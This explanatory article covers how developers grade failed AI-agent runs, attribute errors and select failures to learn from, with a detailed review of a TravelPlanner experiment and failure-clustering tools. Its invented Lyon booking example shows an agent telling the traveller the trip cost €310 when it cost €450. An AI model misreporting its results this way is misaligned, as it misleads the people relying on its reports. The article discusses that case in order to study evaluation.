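# Choosing which failures an AI agent should learn from, and when an LLM can grade in place of a person

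## How agents fail, who judges them, and how they learn from it

An AI agent is a large language model (LLM) that carries out a task over many steps, using tools or acting in an environment such as a web shop, a code repository or a booking system. Agents fail often enough that developers use the failures to improve them. They show some of the failed runs to the agent, study them and change its instructions, or train the underlying model on corrected versions. First, someone has to decide which runs failed, what went wrong and which ones are worth learning from. People still make many of these decisions, but developers now pass a growing share of them to other LLMs.

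The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma et al., 2026) divides an LLM agent into reasoning, memory, planning and tool use. These parts work in a loop in which the agent takes in an observation, retrieves relevant memories, chooses an action, calls a tool and stores the result. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness or scaffold, runs the tool calls and feeds the results back. The same model can behave quite differently in a different harness, so "the agent" always means the model and harness together.

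### A booking that breaks the budget

Take an invented case. A traveller in Paris asks an agent for a return train to Lyon and two nights in a hotel, for no more than €400 in all. The run goes like this:

1. The agent searches for trains. The tool returns two non-refundable return fares, €110 with a change and €170 direct.
2. The agent reasons that a direct train suits a short trip and buys the €170 ticket. That leaves €230.
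3. It searches for hotels. Only two rooms are free, at €120 and €140 a night.
4. It takes €140 for the price of the whole stay and books that room. The hotel charges €280.
5. It writes to the traveller that train and hotel together came to €310, well within the budget.

The true total is €450. The step-by-step record of such a run is a trajectory (often called a "trace" or "transcript"), and a trajectory in which the agent did not complete its task correctly is a failure case. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) splits every step into a thought, an action and an observation, which is whatever the environment returns. It also distinguishes mistakes from failures. An agent that books the wrong room but notices and cancels in time has made a mistake and recovered from it.

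The agent's closing message to the traveller is part of the trajectory, but it is poor evidence of what happened. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* therefore separates the trajectory from the outcome, which is the state of the environment when the run ends. When an agent says it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether the database holds a reservation.

A single trajectory also shows only one way the agent might handle the task. LLMs usually choose their words with some randomness, so the same agent may buy the €110 ticket tomorrow. A rollout is a run of the agent from a given point, not necessarily the beginning, to the end of the task. For example, a developer can restore the booking system to its state after step 1 and let the agent continue ten times. If the agent picks the cheap train in nine of those rollouts, the failure was largely bad luck, but if it never does,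 it has a habit that needs correcting.

### Programs, people and LLMs as graders

A few lines of code can grade the Lyon trip by adding up the charges and comparing the sum with 400. Travel planning suits this kind of grading because many of a traveller's wishes can be written as rules. *TravelPlanner* (2024), a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) for planning agents, makes the total budget one of the hard constraints on a plan. In a trip-booking task in *AGIBenchmark* (2026), a program inspects the final bookings and accepts any combination of tickets and hotel that satisfies the rules, including a limit of 290.00 on new spending. Other checks cover the agent's conduct along the way, such as never holding two hotel stays at once. The task also checks the agent's honesty by requiring the spending it reports to match the real figure to within 0.01, which the Lyon agent would also fail to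 do.

Program graders are fast, cheap and repeatable. In *TREK*, a travel benchmark that uses only program graders, Chen (2026) argues that LLM graders cannot certify that a traveller could actually carry out a plan, and that nobody can reproduce or audit their scores. But a program can wrongly fail answers that its author didn't foresee. Anthropic describes a grader that penalised "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…". It also describes a flight-booking test that Claude Opus 4.5 formally failed after finding a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected solution. Some qualities are also beyond simple checks, such as whether an agent explained a refund clearly or whether a research report covers what matters.

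People can judge such things, and developers commonly check other graders against human verdicts, usually verdicts that several people agreed on. Human graders are slow and expensive, and they disagree with one another, sometimes because the task was vague. Anthropic considers a task well made if two experts in the field would independently reach the same verdict on it.

An LLM grader falls between the two. It receives the task, the trajectory or final result, and grading instructions, and returns a verdict or a score. It can handle free text and solutions nobody anticipated, and can grade thousands of runs overnight. But it may give different verdicts on the same run, costs more than code, and needs to be checked against human judgement before anyone relies on it. Anthropic advises letting the grader answer "Unknown" when it lacks the information to decide, so that it doesn't have to invent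 a verdict.

The instructions usually take the form of a rubric, a term borrowed from education. *Autorubric* (2026), a software framework for grading with rubrics, defines one as a set of criteria with descriptions of the levels of performance. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, sort rubrics by how finely they divide the judgement. With a holistic rubric, the grader gives one overall score, such as rating a trip from 1 to 5. With an analytic rubric, the grader scores aspects such as cost, convenience and communication separately. With an atomic rubric, the grader answers yes-or-no questions, such as "Did the agent state the true total?" Finer questions leave the grader less room for interpretation, but someone has to think of them all beforehand. A rubric that doesn't mention the total won't draw the grader's attention to the €310.

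Many evaluations use more than one kind of judge. *GroupTravelBench* (2026) requires each travel plan to pass nine program checks, and has an LLM score the quality of the process on five scales from 1 to 5, quoting the dialogue as evidence for each score. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (Wattamwar, Anandani and Kakirwar, 2026) describes a similar division for data analysis, in which a program checks that the numbers are right and an LLM reads the trajectory to see whether the agent reached them by a valid method or by luck.

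### What a failure can change

An agent doesn't improve just because it was judged to have failed. Some part of it has to change in response. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) lists the parts that can change: the model, its context (the text it works from), its tools and its architecture.

The quickest way to teach an agent from a failure is to put an example in its prompt. The developer adds the Lyon case, with a note on what went wrong or a corrected plan, to the text the agent reads before each task. In *Optimizing Large Language Models for Dynamic Constraints through Human-in-the-Loop Discriminators*, Wei, Miin and Miin (2024) added selected plans to a travel-planning agent's prompt. But a prompt has limited room, and the agent sees the same examples for every task, whether or not they are relevant. A variant in *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) stores whole trajectories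 and retrieves the ones relevant to each task.

A written lesson takes less space than a trajectory. Reflexion, a 2023 method that *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) treats as an early pioneer, turns feedback on a failed attempt into guidance for the next one. Later systems such as ExpeL and ReasoningBank also draw lessons from successes. An LLM usually writes the lessons. In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026), the prompt for a failed run instructs the model to work out why the trajectory failed before summarising any lessons. The template for lessons from successful runs includes a field for when the advice applies and when it does not. This field matters because otherwise sound advice, such as "Multiply the room price by the number of nights", is wrong on a site that quotes the price of the full stay. *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (2026)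 also requires each lesson to link to the trajectory behind it, so that developers can trace bad advice to its source.

Often the better remedy is for the developer to change the agent's surroundings. If the hotel tool returned the total price of the stay instead of the nightly rate, the agent could not make the misreading in step 4 and would have nothing to remember. *Insights Generator* (Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues, 2026) describes the informal way developers usually find such fixes. They use evaluation results to identify failed runs, read a handful, form a theory, change something and try again. What they fix therefore depends largely on which runs they read. Developers can also use the failed tasks to test later versions of the agent, and Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures.

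Fine-tuning, which means further training that alters the model's internal weights, goes deepest. Its common form for agents makes no use of failures at all. Lv, E and colleagues (2026), in *FailForge*, describe the procedure for programming agents: sample several trajectories per task, keep those that pass the tests, train on them and throw the rest away. A task on which every attempt fails thus contributes nothing, although it marks exactly what the model cannot yet do. Researchers have found several ways to put the discarded runs to work:

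- *Trial and Error* (2024) pairs each failed trajectory with an expert's successful one on the same task and trains the model to prefer the success.
- Ding (2026), in *AgentHER*, changes the goal to fit the run. The Lyon trajectory is a poor answer to a €400 budget but a fair demonstration of booking a trip for no more than €450, at least once someone corrects the closing message.
- FailForge has an agent diagnose the failed attempts, with the known correct solution at hand, and write a general procedure for problems of that type. A separate LLM rejects any procedure that gives the solution away. The model then tries the task again with the procedure in view, and successful attempts join the training data after the procedure has been cut out, so that the trained model has to absorb the method and cannot lean on the hint.

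### Grading, attribution and selection

People often use "evaluating" or "analysing" failures to mean three different judgements. Grading determines whether a run failed. Failure attribution identifies the step that caused the failure or, in a team of agents, the agent responsible. Selection picks the failures worth learning from.

| Job | Question | Answer for the Lyon trip | What would settle it |
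|---|---|---|---|
| Grading | Did the run fail? | Yes, by €50 | The charges in the booking system |
| Attribution | Where did it go wrong? | Open to argument: the ticket or the room | Changing one step and seeing how the run ends |
| Selection | Is this case worth using? | Depends on the agent and on the other cases | The agent's success on new tasks afterwards |

Someone who grades the Lyon run correctly may still blame the wrong step. The budget was already lost before the agent misread the room price in step 4, the most obvious error, because the ticket and the cheaper room would have come to €410. With the €110 ticket, the agent could have misread the price in the same way and finished at €390. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) calls an error decisive if correcting it, and then continuing correctly, would have turned the failure into a success.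 If several errors qualify, it picks the earliest. By that definition, the decisive error was buying the ticket. Rahman and colleagues instead judge each step on what the agent knew at the time. The agent had not yet seen any hotel prices when it bought the ticket in step 2, so an annotator might well excuse the purchase. Neither definition is wrong, but a developer would work on a different part of the agent depending on which one they used, and the program that added up the charges can't help them choose.

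Selecting which failures to learn from requires knowledge that the trajectory does not contain. Suppose a developer has 300 failure cases and room for three in the prompt. A failure is informative if using it raises the agent's success on new tasks more than using other cases would. Even a perfectly diagnosed failure can be useless by that standard, because the agent may make the error once in fifty runs, another example may already cover it, or the model may be unable to follow the lesson however clearly it is written. Wei and colleagues call the person or model that ranks cases by their likely usefulness a discriminator. Their human discriminator scored each travel request by its difficulty, counting such things as days, cities and travellers, without having to trace any failure to an error.

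*Repairs for Whom?* (Liao and Liang, 2026) also separates identifying the faulty step from choosing a repair, which is a change to one step in a failed trajectory, meant to turn it into a success. A repair's value depends on which agent continues the run. For example, buying the cheap ticket rescues an agent that then books either room, but does little for one that would spend the savings on a restaurant. A repair must therefore be judged for the deployed agent, meaning the exact model, prompt and settings that will take over from the changed step.

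In practice the same LLM often does all three jobs, largely because the alternatives take so much work. Three experts working for Zhang and colleagues spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours attributing 184 failures, or nearly half an hour of expert time per failure. When an agent had used a web browser, they had to visit the sites themselves to find out whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it. Some trajectories run to 200 steps, and an agent in commercial use produces more trajectories in a day than a team could read in a month. Properly testing a selection of failures takes even more work, because it means running the agent on new tasks with and without each one. An LLM can read a trajectory once and reply with a verdict, a faulty step and an estimate of the lesson's value.

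The saving makes all three answers depend on the same reading, so one misreading can spoil them all. If an LLM mistakes €140 for the price of the stay, it will pass the Lyon run, and runs that pass are never considered when choosing lessons.

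## Measuring how much a failure case teaches

A developer with 300 failure cases and room for three in the prompt can find out what a case is worth by using it and seeing whether the agent gets better. Call the case c. Its value is

V(c) = S(with c) − S(without c)

where S is the agent's success rate on held-out tasks, meaning tasks that played no part in producing or choosing the cases. If the agent completes 30% of those tasks without the case and 34% with it, the case is worth four points. By this measure, the informative failures are those with the highest values.

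### Adding one case at a time

The measurement takes five steps:

1. Fix the agent, and fix how it will use the case, for instance as an example in the prompt or as a written lesson.
2. Run the agent on the held-out tasks without the case, several times over, and average the success rates.
3. Add one case, change nothing else, and run the same tasks the same number of times.
4. Subtract the average without the case from the average with it.
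5. Do the same for every other case and rank the cases by the difference.

The reruns are needed because an agent may pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. Even with reruns, the top-ranked case will usually look more useful than it is. Suppose ten cases are equally useful, and the agent has a 6% chance of passing each of 180 tasks. With three runs per case, luck alone will put the best-looking case about 1.6 percentage points above the average of the ten. The developer should therefore test the top-ranked case again on fresh tasks before trusting its score.

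Like a repair, a case has a value only for a particular agent, and that value also depends on how the agent uses the case. A case about multiplying the nightly rate by the number of nights is worth nothing to a model that already does so. The values of separate cases also can't simply be added, because two cases that teach the same lesson may be worth four points each but still only four together. This is one reason to sample across types of failure.

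The main drawback is the number of runs required. Running 180 tasks three times each takes 540 runs per case, or 162,000 runs for all 300 cases, which is a reason to consider ranking the cases by a measure that needs less computation.

### Difficulty, frequency and opinion

A task's difficulty is a poor guide to how much a failure teaches, though it is the easiest thing to rank by because a program can compute it from the request before the agent runs. A task may be hard because it needs an ability the model lacks, which no example will supply. An easy task can also expose an error that affects many others. The Lyon trip has only one traveller, one destination and two nights, but an agent that mistakes the nightly rate for the price of the whole stay will get most hotel bookings wrong.

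Frequency is more reliably related to value, because it limits how much a lesson can help. If a kind of error spoils 4% of runs, a lesson that eliminates it and does nothing else can raise the success rate by at most four percentage points. The gain may well be smaller, because some of those runs would still fail from another error and the agent may be unable to follow the lesson. Frequency is therefore better for ruling cases out than for ranking the ones that remain.

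An LLM can also read a case and estimate its worth, but it first has to understand the failure. Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested that ability in *BenchTrace*, using 1,821 trajectories from six kinds of task. Two LLMs had annotated the failures, and a human expert had settled their disagreements about the important ones. The researchers asked GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B whether each trajectory left room for improvement, which steps were at fault and what the agent had done wrong there. Both models nearly always recognised room for improvement, but they got all three answers right on fewer than 30% of trajectories. Diagnosis was least accurate in group travel planning, where GPT-4.1 scored 0.29 out of 1 even though the researchers had told it which steps to look at, compared with 0.75 across all six kinds of task. Both models are older, and today's best may read failures more accurately,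 but even an accurate reading would not tell the developer how much the case will help another agent.

### Avoiding the same failure later

Huang and colleagues also measured whether a past failure changes what an agent does afterwards. The agent first goes through an old trajectory that contains a certain kind of failure, then through up to nine others that do not. The researchers then put it into the same trajectory or a related one, just before a failure of that kind, and let it continue. The failure avoidance rate is the share of the 3,564 test cases in which the agent does not repeat the failure. Starting at that point ensures that the agent faces the situation where the failure can occur, which an ordinary rerun cannot guarantee.

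Measuring avoidance reveals changes that success rates miss, particularly on hard tasks. In the text-adventure games of Jericho, an agent scores only after a long series of correct moves, so avoiding one error rarely changes the score. Seven methods tested there with Qwen3-32B all scored between 23.0 and 25.0 out of 100, while their avoidance rates ranged from 29.0% to 43.1%.

But a method can score better than another while avoiding fewer failures. One of the seven methods, ReAct, is a plain agent that alternates reasoning with actions and carries nothing over from earlier runs. Another, ReMem, lets the agent reason about its stored memories and consolidate them. In BabyAI, where the agent moves around a grid, ReMem won 33.5% of games and ReAct won 4.9%, but ReMem avoided the target failure 14.6% of the time, compared with 24.0% for ReAct. In group travel planning, ReAct had the best score,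 although five of the six learning methods avoided more failures.

One cause is that agents write lessons that fit only the run they came from. For example, a lesson that Huang and colleagues print from a detective game consists largely of room names and directions, including which way to leave the chief's office. When the old failure came from a different Jericho subtask and the test followed immediately, all six learning methods scored below ReAct's 23.9. AutoSkill, which stores lessons as reusable skills, had the highest avoidance rate (46.2%) and the lowest score (17.6). Jericho has only 175 test cases of this type, spread over several distances between lesson and test, so the individual figures are rough.

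How avoidance is scored may also explain some of the gap. For an error confined to a single step, a program checks that the agent never again produces an observation from the failed steps, so an agent that takes different but useless actions still passes. To validate the program, a human annotator and Claude Sonnet 4.6 independently judged 180 cases. They agreed on 132, and the program's label matched their judgment in 81.8% of those.

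Huang and colleagues conclude that agents forget lessons as they go through more trajectories. With EvoTest, a method that rewrites the agent's prompt, the avoidance rate on repeats of the same Jericho trajectory fell from 48.1% immediately after the lesson to 16.7% after nine other trajectories. But ReAct's rate also fell over the same interval, from 23.3% to 8.3%, even though ReAct has no memory, so some of EvoTest's drop must come from differences between the test cases.

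For single-step errors, the researchers also found that agents avoided the later failure in 48.5% of cases when the model had correctly located and diagnosed the earlier one, and in 37.3% otherwise. The published figures imply a rate of only about 21% when the model found the right steps but misdiagnosed them. Failures that are easy to diagnose may also be easy to avoid, so the correct diagnosis may not be the cause. It still seems worth checking a lesson's diagnosis before giving the lesson to an agent. A developer can use avoidance to see whether a lesson has taken effect, but needs to measure success on new tasks to rank it against other lessons.

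### TravelPlanner and its pass rates

An early attempt to compare discriminators with measured values used *TravelPlanner*, a benchmark from 2024. It has 1,225 requests, with 45 for training, 180 for validation and 1,000 for testing (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *IMAGINE*). The agent must plan a trip of several days, including transport, meals, attractions and accommodation. In the two-stage mode, it first uses search tools to gather the facts from nearly four million records, while in the sole-planning mode it receives the relevant facts in its prompt.

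A program then checks each plan against eight commonsense constraints, such as not visiting the same attraction twice, and up to five hard constraints, which concern budget, room type, room rules, cuisine and transport. The results come as several pass rates:

- The micro rate is the share of individual constraints that the plans satisfy.
- The macro rate is the share of plans that satisfy every constraint in one family, either commonsense or hard.
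- The final pass rate is the share of plans that satisfy both families in full.

These can differ widely. If an agent must satisfy thirteen constraints and meets each one 90% of the time, independently of the others, only about a quarter of its plans pass. *TREK* reports a final pass rate of 0.6% for the benchmark's own two-stage agent, running on GPT-4 Turbo.

### A formula against a small LLM

In October 2024, Wei and colleagues had GPT-4o read the benchmark's evaluation code and write a prompt explaining the constraints. GPT-4 Turbo was given the facts and wrote the plans. The researchers then drew ten plans at random and used two discriminators to estimate which would help most as an example in the prompt.

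To find the true order, they mostly followed the five steps above. They added each of the ten plans in turn, ran the 180 validation requests three times and averaged the results, generating 5,400 new plans in all. But they ranked the ten by commonsense pass rate instead of final pass rate. The commonsense rate is less noisy, because 180 plans yield 1,440 commonsense checks and only a handful of final passes, but it is a less direct measure of whether a plan would work for a traveller.

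The "human discriminator" was a formula that the researchers wrote by hand. It adds up six difficulty scores for each request:

| Feature of the request | Points |
|---|---|
| Length | 0 for three days, 1 for five, 2 for seven |
| Cities | 0 for one, 1 for two, 2 for three |
| Travellers | 1 for each person after the first |
| Room rules | 1 for each rule, such as allowing pets |
| Cuisines | 1 for each cuisine requested |
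| Transport | 1 if the request rules something out, such as flights |

A five-day trip to two cities for three people, with a pet-friendly room, two cuisines and no flights, scores 1 + 1 + 2 + 1 + 2 + 1 = 8. The plainest possible three-day trip for eight people scores 7. Wei and colleagues meant every feature to have equal weight. In *IMAGINE*, Zhang and colleagues describe new requests made by TravelPlanner's method, in which three-day trips visit one city, five-day trips two and seven-day trips three. If the original requests follow the same pattern, though, the formula counts trip length twice, once as days and once as cities.

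The researchers used gpt-4o-mini, a small, cheap model even at the time, as the LLM discriminator. They gave it each plan with the evaluation code, and told it to favour plans with features the code checks and to score each plan's usefulness as an example from 1 to 100. They averaged ten scores per plan.

So the experiment compared a difficulty formula, applied to the request, with a small LLM's opinion of the plan and the code. People used their judgement to design the formula, but a program could have applied it. No person read the ten plans and judged which would teach the agent most. The researchers drew the plans at random, whether or not they had failed, so the results are more about the value of examples in general than the value of failures.

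Wei and colleagues also graded the two discriminators by different yardsticks. For the LLM they counted how often it avoided putting the worst plan first, and it always did. That is a low bar, since a random choice among ten plans clears it nine times out of ten. For the formula they reported R², the share of the variation in pass rates that the difficulty score accounts for. The text puts it above 0.5 on all metrics, but the paper's own table has two values well below that:

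| Pass rate | R² with the difficulty score |
|---|---|
| Commonsense, micro | 0.691 |
| Commonsense, macro | 0.787 |
| Hard constraints, micro | 0.753 |
| Hard constraints, macro | 0.199 |
| Final | 0.313 |

With only ten plans, an R² below about 0.4 is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The formula therefore tracked how many constraints the plans satisfied, but there is no good evidence that it tracked how many plans passed. R² also does not show the direction of a relationship, so it would be the same whether harder requests made better or worse examples.

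### Three plans out of 180

The researchers then added each discriminator's top plan to the generated prompt and reran the validation requests. The results below are converted from percentages to numbers of plans.

| Prompt | Final pass rate | Plans that passed | Passed all commonsense constraints | Passed all hard constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original baseline | 5.55% | 10 | 32 | 51 |
| Generated prompt | 2.78% | 5 | 28 | 40 |
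| Generated prompt + LLM's pick | 6.11% | 11 | 30 | 24 |
| Generated prompt + formula's pick | 7.78% | 14 | 20 | about 24 |
| Hand-edited prompt | 12.78% | 23 | 49 | 77 |

The paper's abstract reports a 40.2% improvement over the baseline, from 10 plans to 14. But the baseline used a different prompt and received the travel data in a less orderly format. By the definition of a case's value, the right comparison is with the same prompt without the example. Compared with that prompt, the example picked by the formula adds nine plans, or 5.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 0.4 to 9.6). The example picked by the LLM adds six plans, or 3.3 points (roughly −0.9 to 7.6). Only the first gain is distinguishable from zero, and only barely. It is also unclear how much of either gain came from good selection. Wei and colleagues did not test a randomly chosen plan, so perhaps any example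 would have helped.

The difference between the two picks is three plans, or 1.7 points, with a 95% interval of about plus or minus 5 points. The data are therefore compatible with the formula being clearly better, the two being equal, or the LLM being somewhat better. Both agents faced the same 180 requests, which makes the comparison more precise than one between separate samples, but still not precise enough to tell which pick is better. Even if the agent with the formula's pick solved all 11 requests that the other agent solved and three more, three differences in the same direction would occur by chance a quarter of the time.

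A researcher would need about 3,600 requests per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 1.7 points between two separate samples. If both arms used the same requests, and outcomes differed on 5% of them, about 1,400 would be enough. Both numbers exceed the size of TravelPlanner, but collecting that many requests is feasible because programs do the grading and can help make the tasks. For *IMAGINE*, Zhang and colleagues generated 4,105 new requests by combining cities, dates and constraints and having GPT-4o phrase them, though they did not check that every request had a solution.

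A further problem is that both examples made the agent worse at hard constraints. The number of plans that satisfied all of them fell from 40 to about 24, and the micro rate fell from 37.14% to 14.29% with the LLM's pick and to 24.05% with the formula's. The final pass rate still rose because more of the plans that passed on one family of constraints also passed on the other. With the generated prompt, 28 plans passed on commonsense and 40 on hard constraints, but only five passed on both. With the formula's pick, 20 passed on commonsense and about 24 on hard constraints, and 14 passed on both.

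The commonsense micro rate also fell, from 81.39% to 67.92% with the LLM's pick and to 70.69% with the formula's, even though both picks raised the final pass rate. Wei and colleagues had used commonsense pass rates to establish the true order. The same case can rank at opposite ends depending on the measure of success, so anyone who ranks cases has to choose the measure first.

The best-performing prompt contained advice that the researchers wrote by hand about the constraints the baseline failed most often, and nothing picked by a discriminator. It produced 23 successful plans, 13 more than the baseline. That is a gap of 7.2 percentage points, with an interval of about plus or minus 6, though the tidier data format may account for some of the gain. Later comparisons can hide the fact that this result involved no discriminator. For example, *Decoupled Travel Planning with Behavior Forest*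 (2026) lists the work of Wei and colleagues at 12.78%, which is the hand-edited prompt's result.

### TravelPlanner since the experiment

Small models with little help still fail most of the benchmark's requests. In *Toward Effective and Reliable LLM Agents via Dynamic Ontology* (2026), a ReAct agent using DeepSeek-v4-flash passed 15.3% of requests. In *State-Centric Decision Process*, Jeong, Masukawa and colleagues (2026) report 7.2% for ReAct with Gemini-3.1-flash-lite on the 180 validation requests. Models that reason at length do better when they are given all the facts. On the 1,000 test requests in sole-planning mode, *IMAGINE* reports 7% for GPT-4o and 40% for DeepSeek-R1.

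The software around the model has made a bigger difference. Jeong and colleagues turned each constraint into a condition the agent must verify before continuing, and the same Gemini model's score rose from 7.2% to 61.7%. Some of that gain came from the environment, which removed options that broke the budget or other constraints before the model could choose them. *TriFlow* (2025), a team of agents running on GPT-4o, reached 91.1%. *Decoupled Travel Planning with Behavior Forest*, which splits the plan into parallel parts that share a budget, reached 91.67% in the two-stage mode and 94.44% in the sole-planning mode. Training also works, and Zhang and colleagues used it to bring a model with only 8 billion parameters to 82.7% on the test set.

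The effect of one well-chosen example in a 2024 prompt looks small compared with gains of this size, and an example can do little to improve the best current systems. At a 94.44% pass rate, ten of the 180 validation plans fail, so no case can raise the score by more than 5.6 points.

For weaker agents, past runs may still help a lot when used together. *Toward Effective and Reliable LLM Agents via Dynamic Ontology* reports that MemP, which distils past trajectories into reusable procedures, scored 51.5% with DeepSeek-v4-flash, compared with 15.3% for plain ReAct. A 36-point gap would be clear even on 180 requests. However, it measures the effect of the method and its whole memory, not how much any single trajectory contributed.

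## Grouping failures into types and sampling across them

Measuring the value of 300 failure cases one at a time would take 162,000 runs. If the failures fall into eight types, the developer can instead test one typical case of each type, which takes 4,320 runs.

Grouping failures helps only if they recur, and there is some evidence that they do. *DeepEdu-F* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) ran an agent through 500 financial-reasoning tasks while an LLM kept adding to the agent's list of lessons. The agent failed 142 of the tasks. An LLM described each error and its probable cause, and the researchers compared the descriptions using embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together when texts have similar meanings. They counted two failures as related if their similarity exceeded 0.8 out of a maximum of 1. Of the 142 failures, 115 (81%) resembled at least one later failure, and 73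 resembled at least five. The threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and descriptions of errors in financial tasks will share a lot of vocabulary whatever the cause, so 81% may be too high.

### Reading a sample and naming the faults

Someone has to read some failures before anyone can group them. The usual way is to draw a random sample, write a short note on each case and group the notes that describe the same fault. A sample of 30 from 300 failures has about an 80% chance of including at least one example of a fault that causes 5% of them. The notes should describe what the agent did, not what the task was about. A note that reads "took the nightly rate for the price of the stay" can be matched to a similar case in Rome, which would be missed if the note read "got the Lyon hotel wrong".

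AutoLibra is a system that leaves the noticing to people and gives the sorting to LLMs. Zhu, Cuvin and colleagues (2026), in *AutoLibra*, modelled it on thematic analysis, a method from the social sciences in which researchers label passages of text and then group the labels into themes. It works as follows:

1. A person reads a trajectory and comments on what the agent did well or badly, which takes less than five minutes. General remarks such as "good at solving the task" are not allowed.
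2. An LLM splits the comment into separate points and links each one to something the agent did. For example, one user liked the consistent holiday itinerary an agent had produced but complained that the agent froze near the end. That makes one positive point and one negative point.
3. An LLM groups points about similar behaviour, whether they are praise or criticism. The complaint about freezing goes with another user's praise for an agent that ran a script quickly, because both concern responsiveness.
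4. Each group becomes a metric, with a definition and examples of good and bad behaviour. An LLM grader then marks every trajectory +1, −1 or "not applicable" on each metric.

The researchers first tried a standard clustering algorithm on embeddings of the points, but it mostly grouped them by task instead of behaviour. This is another reason to be careful with the 81% in *DeepEdu-F*, which also depends on embeddings.

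To decide how many metrics to keep, AutoLibra produces sets of different sizes and measures the coverage and redundancy of each. Coverage is the share of people's points that match one of the grader's marks, and redundancy is the share of the grader's marks that match nothing people mentioned. AutoLibra keeps the least redundant set among those with nearly the best coverage. Coverage stopped rising at six to ten metrics. It reached 88% on two web-browsing benchmarks but only 60% on Sotopia, a benchmark of simulated social situations.

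People also checked samples of the LLMs' work. They fully accepted 95% of the links between comments and behaviour, 92% of the grader's marks and 90% of the matches used to calculate coverage. They did not check the grouping, because sorting more than 400 points by hand would have taken too long, so there is only indirect evidence that the groups make sense.

Zhu and colleagues tested whether the metrics could improve an agent in Baba-Is-AI, a text version of a puzzle game in which the player wins by rearranging the rules. Before each of three stages, people commented on 18 trajectories, three from each of six tasks. Their comments produced five metrics in the first stage, five more in the second and one in the third. Within each stage, Gemini 2.5 Flash repeatedly rewrote the agent's prompt to raise the agent's scores on the metrics. The agent's success rate across all 40 tasks rose by more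 than 20%, although the rewrites did not target success directly. The rate dipped in the third stage, when the agent began to overthink.

That is a good result for 54 short comments, which take less than five hours in total at five minutes each. But the 40 tasks include the six that people commented on, so part of the gain may come from practice on those. Success rates on this benchmark are also noisy, with a margin of ±4.6 percentage points for the same model on the public leaderboard.

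The names matter because they determine which failures are grouped together. *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data* (Yuan and Qian, 2026) gives an example from AppWorld, a benchmark where agents use simulated apps. An agent was asked to follow every classical artist on Spotify with at least 16 followers. It looked at only the first page of results, so it followed five and missed a sixth. When asked to accept all the payment requests from roommates and coworkers on Venmo, it accepted two out of ten for the same reason. The paper's system, Forge, stored both failures as "incomplete paginated search". If it had filed them under music and payments, a lesson from one would probably never have been applied to the other.

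In Forge, an LLM classifies each failure by reading its trajectory and the descriptions of the existing types. It then assigns the failure to one of those types, creates a new type or improves the wording of an existing description. The descriptions leave out the names of apps and people, but the original trajectories stay attached to them.

A name can also be too broad. The paper on WebVoyager, a web-browsing benchmark, attributes 44% of failures to the agent getting stuck while navigating. AutoLibra's metrics divide that into poor recovery from errors, wasted steps, wrong turns and trouble with access barriers, each of which would need a different fix.

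### Checking a pattern against every trajectory

A fault that looks common in 30 failures may be rare in the other 270, or just as common in runs that succeeded. Insights Generator, which Manglik and colleagues built at Scale AI, therefore separates proposing a pattern from testing it. An LLM called the orchestrator receives a question, such as why an agent fails, and assigns work to two kinds of LLM agent:

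- **Scouts** read a sample of trajectories and propose patterns that might explain the failures. Their job is to suggest many different ones, without proving any.
- **Investigators** take one proposed pattern each and test it on the whole collection. An investigator can have an LLM answer the same question about every trajectory, store the answers as a new column in a table, and use code to compare the failed runs with the successful ones. It then labels the pattern confirmed, refuted or inconclusive.

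The orchestrator can send out more scouts or investigators until it has enough. Only confirmed patterns go into the final report, each with the share of runs affected, links to examples and a suggested fix.

Suppose a scout proposes that the travel agent fails because it misreads nightly rates. An investigator finds the error in 60 of 300 failed runs and in 40 of 200 successful ones. That is 20% of each group, so the error seldom decides the outcome, perhaps because most travellers have money to spare. A developer who read only the failed runs would have seen the error in 20% of them and might have fixed it first.

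The system found one pattern in failed runs on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level academic questions. In 94 of the 112 failed runs that used Python, the code ran without errors but calculated the wrong thing because the agent had misunderstood the mathematics of the problem. Searching for error messages would not reveal this pattern. In 19 runs the agent cross-checked its result, but none of the checks revealed the mistake because they started from the same misunderstanding.

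The 94 is less certain than the 112, because a program can count the failed runs that used Python, but an LLM had to judge which of them contained the misunderstanding. On two benchmarks, another LLM compared findings from Insights Generator and several competing systems with the trajectories they cited, and rated about 82% of the findings as fully supported. A developer should read a few of the trajectories behind a finding before acting on it.

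### Twelve engineers and two reports

Manglik and colleagues also tested whether the reports help people improve an agent. They recruited twelve professional software engineers who build LLM agents and randomly gave six a report by Insights Generator and six a report by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code had also used scouts and investigators, but without the shared table of trajectories. Nobody told the engineers which system had written their report.

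Each engineer had 90 minutes and a coding assistant to improve the harness of an agent that edits spreadsheets. They could change the prompts and the way the agent worked through a task, but not the model or the number of turns it could take. The researchers then ran each modified agent three times on 100 new tasks, which a program graded cell by cell.

| Version of the agent | Engineers | Tasks passed | Gain over unmodified |
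|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | – | 27.0% | – |
| Modified with Claude Code's report | 6 | 43.2% | 16.2 points |
| Modified with Insights Generator's report | 6 | 57.4% | 30.4 points |

The two groups differ by 14.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.6 to 24.8. If the reports were equally useful, a gap this large would arise by chance about 1.6% of the time (p = 0.016). Removing any single engineer leaves the result significant, so it doesn't depend on one unusually good or bad participant.

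But all six engineers in each group read the same report, so the experiment compared only one report from each system, and another report from either system might have been better or worse. No group worked without a report, so the experiment also can't show whether either report is better than reading a few failures, as developers usually do.

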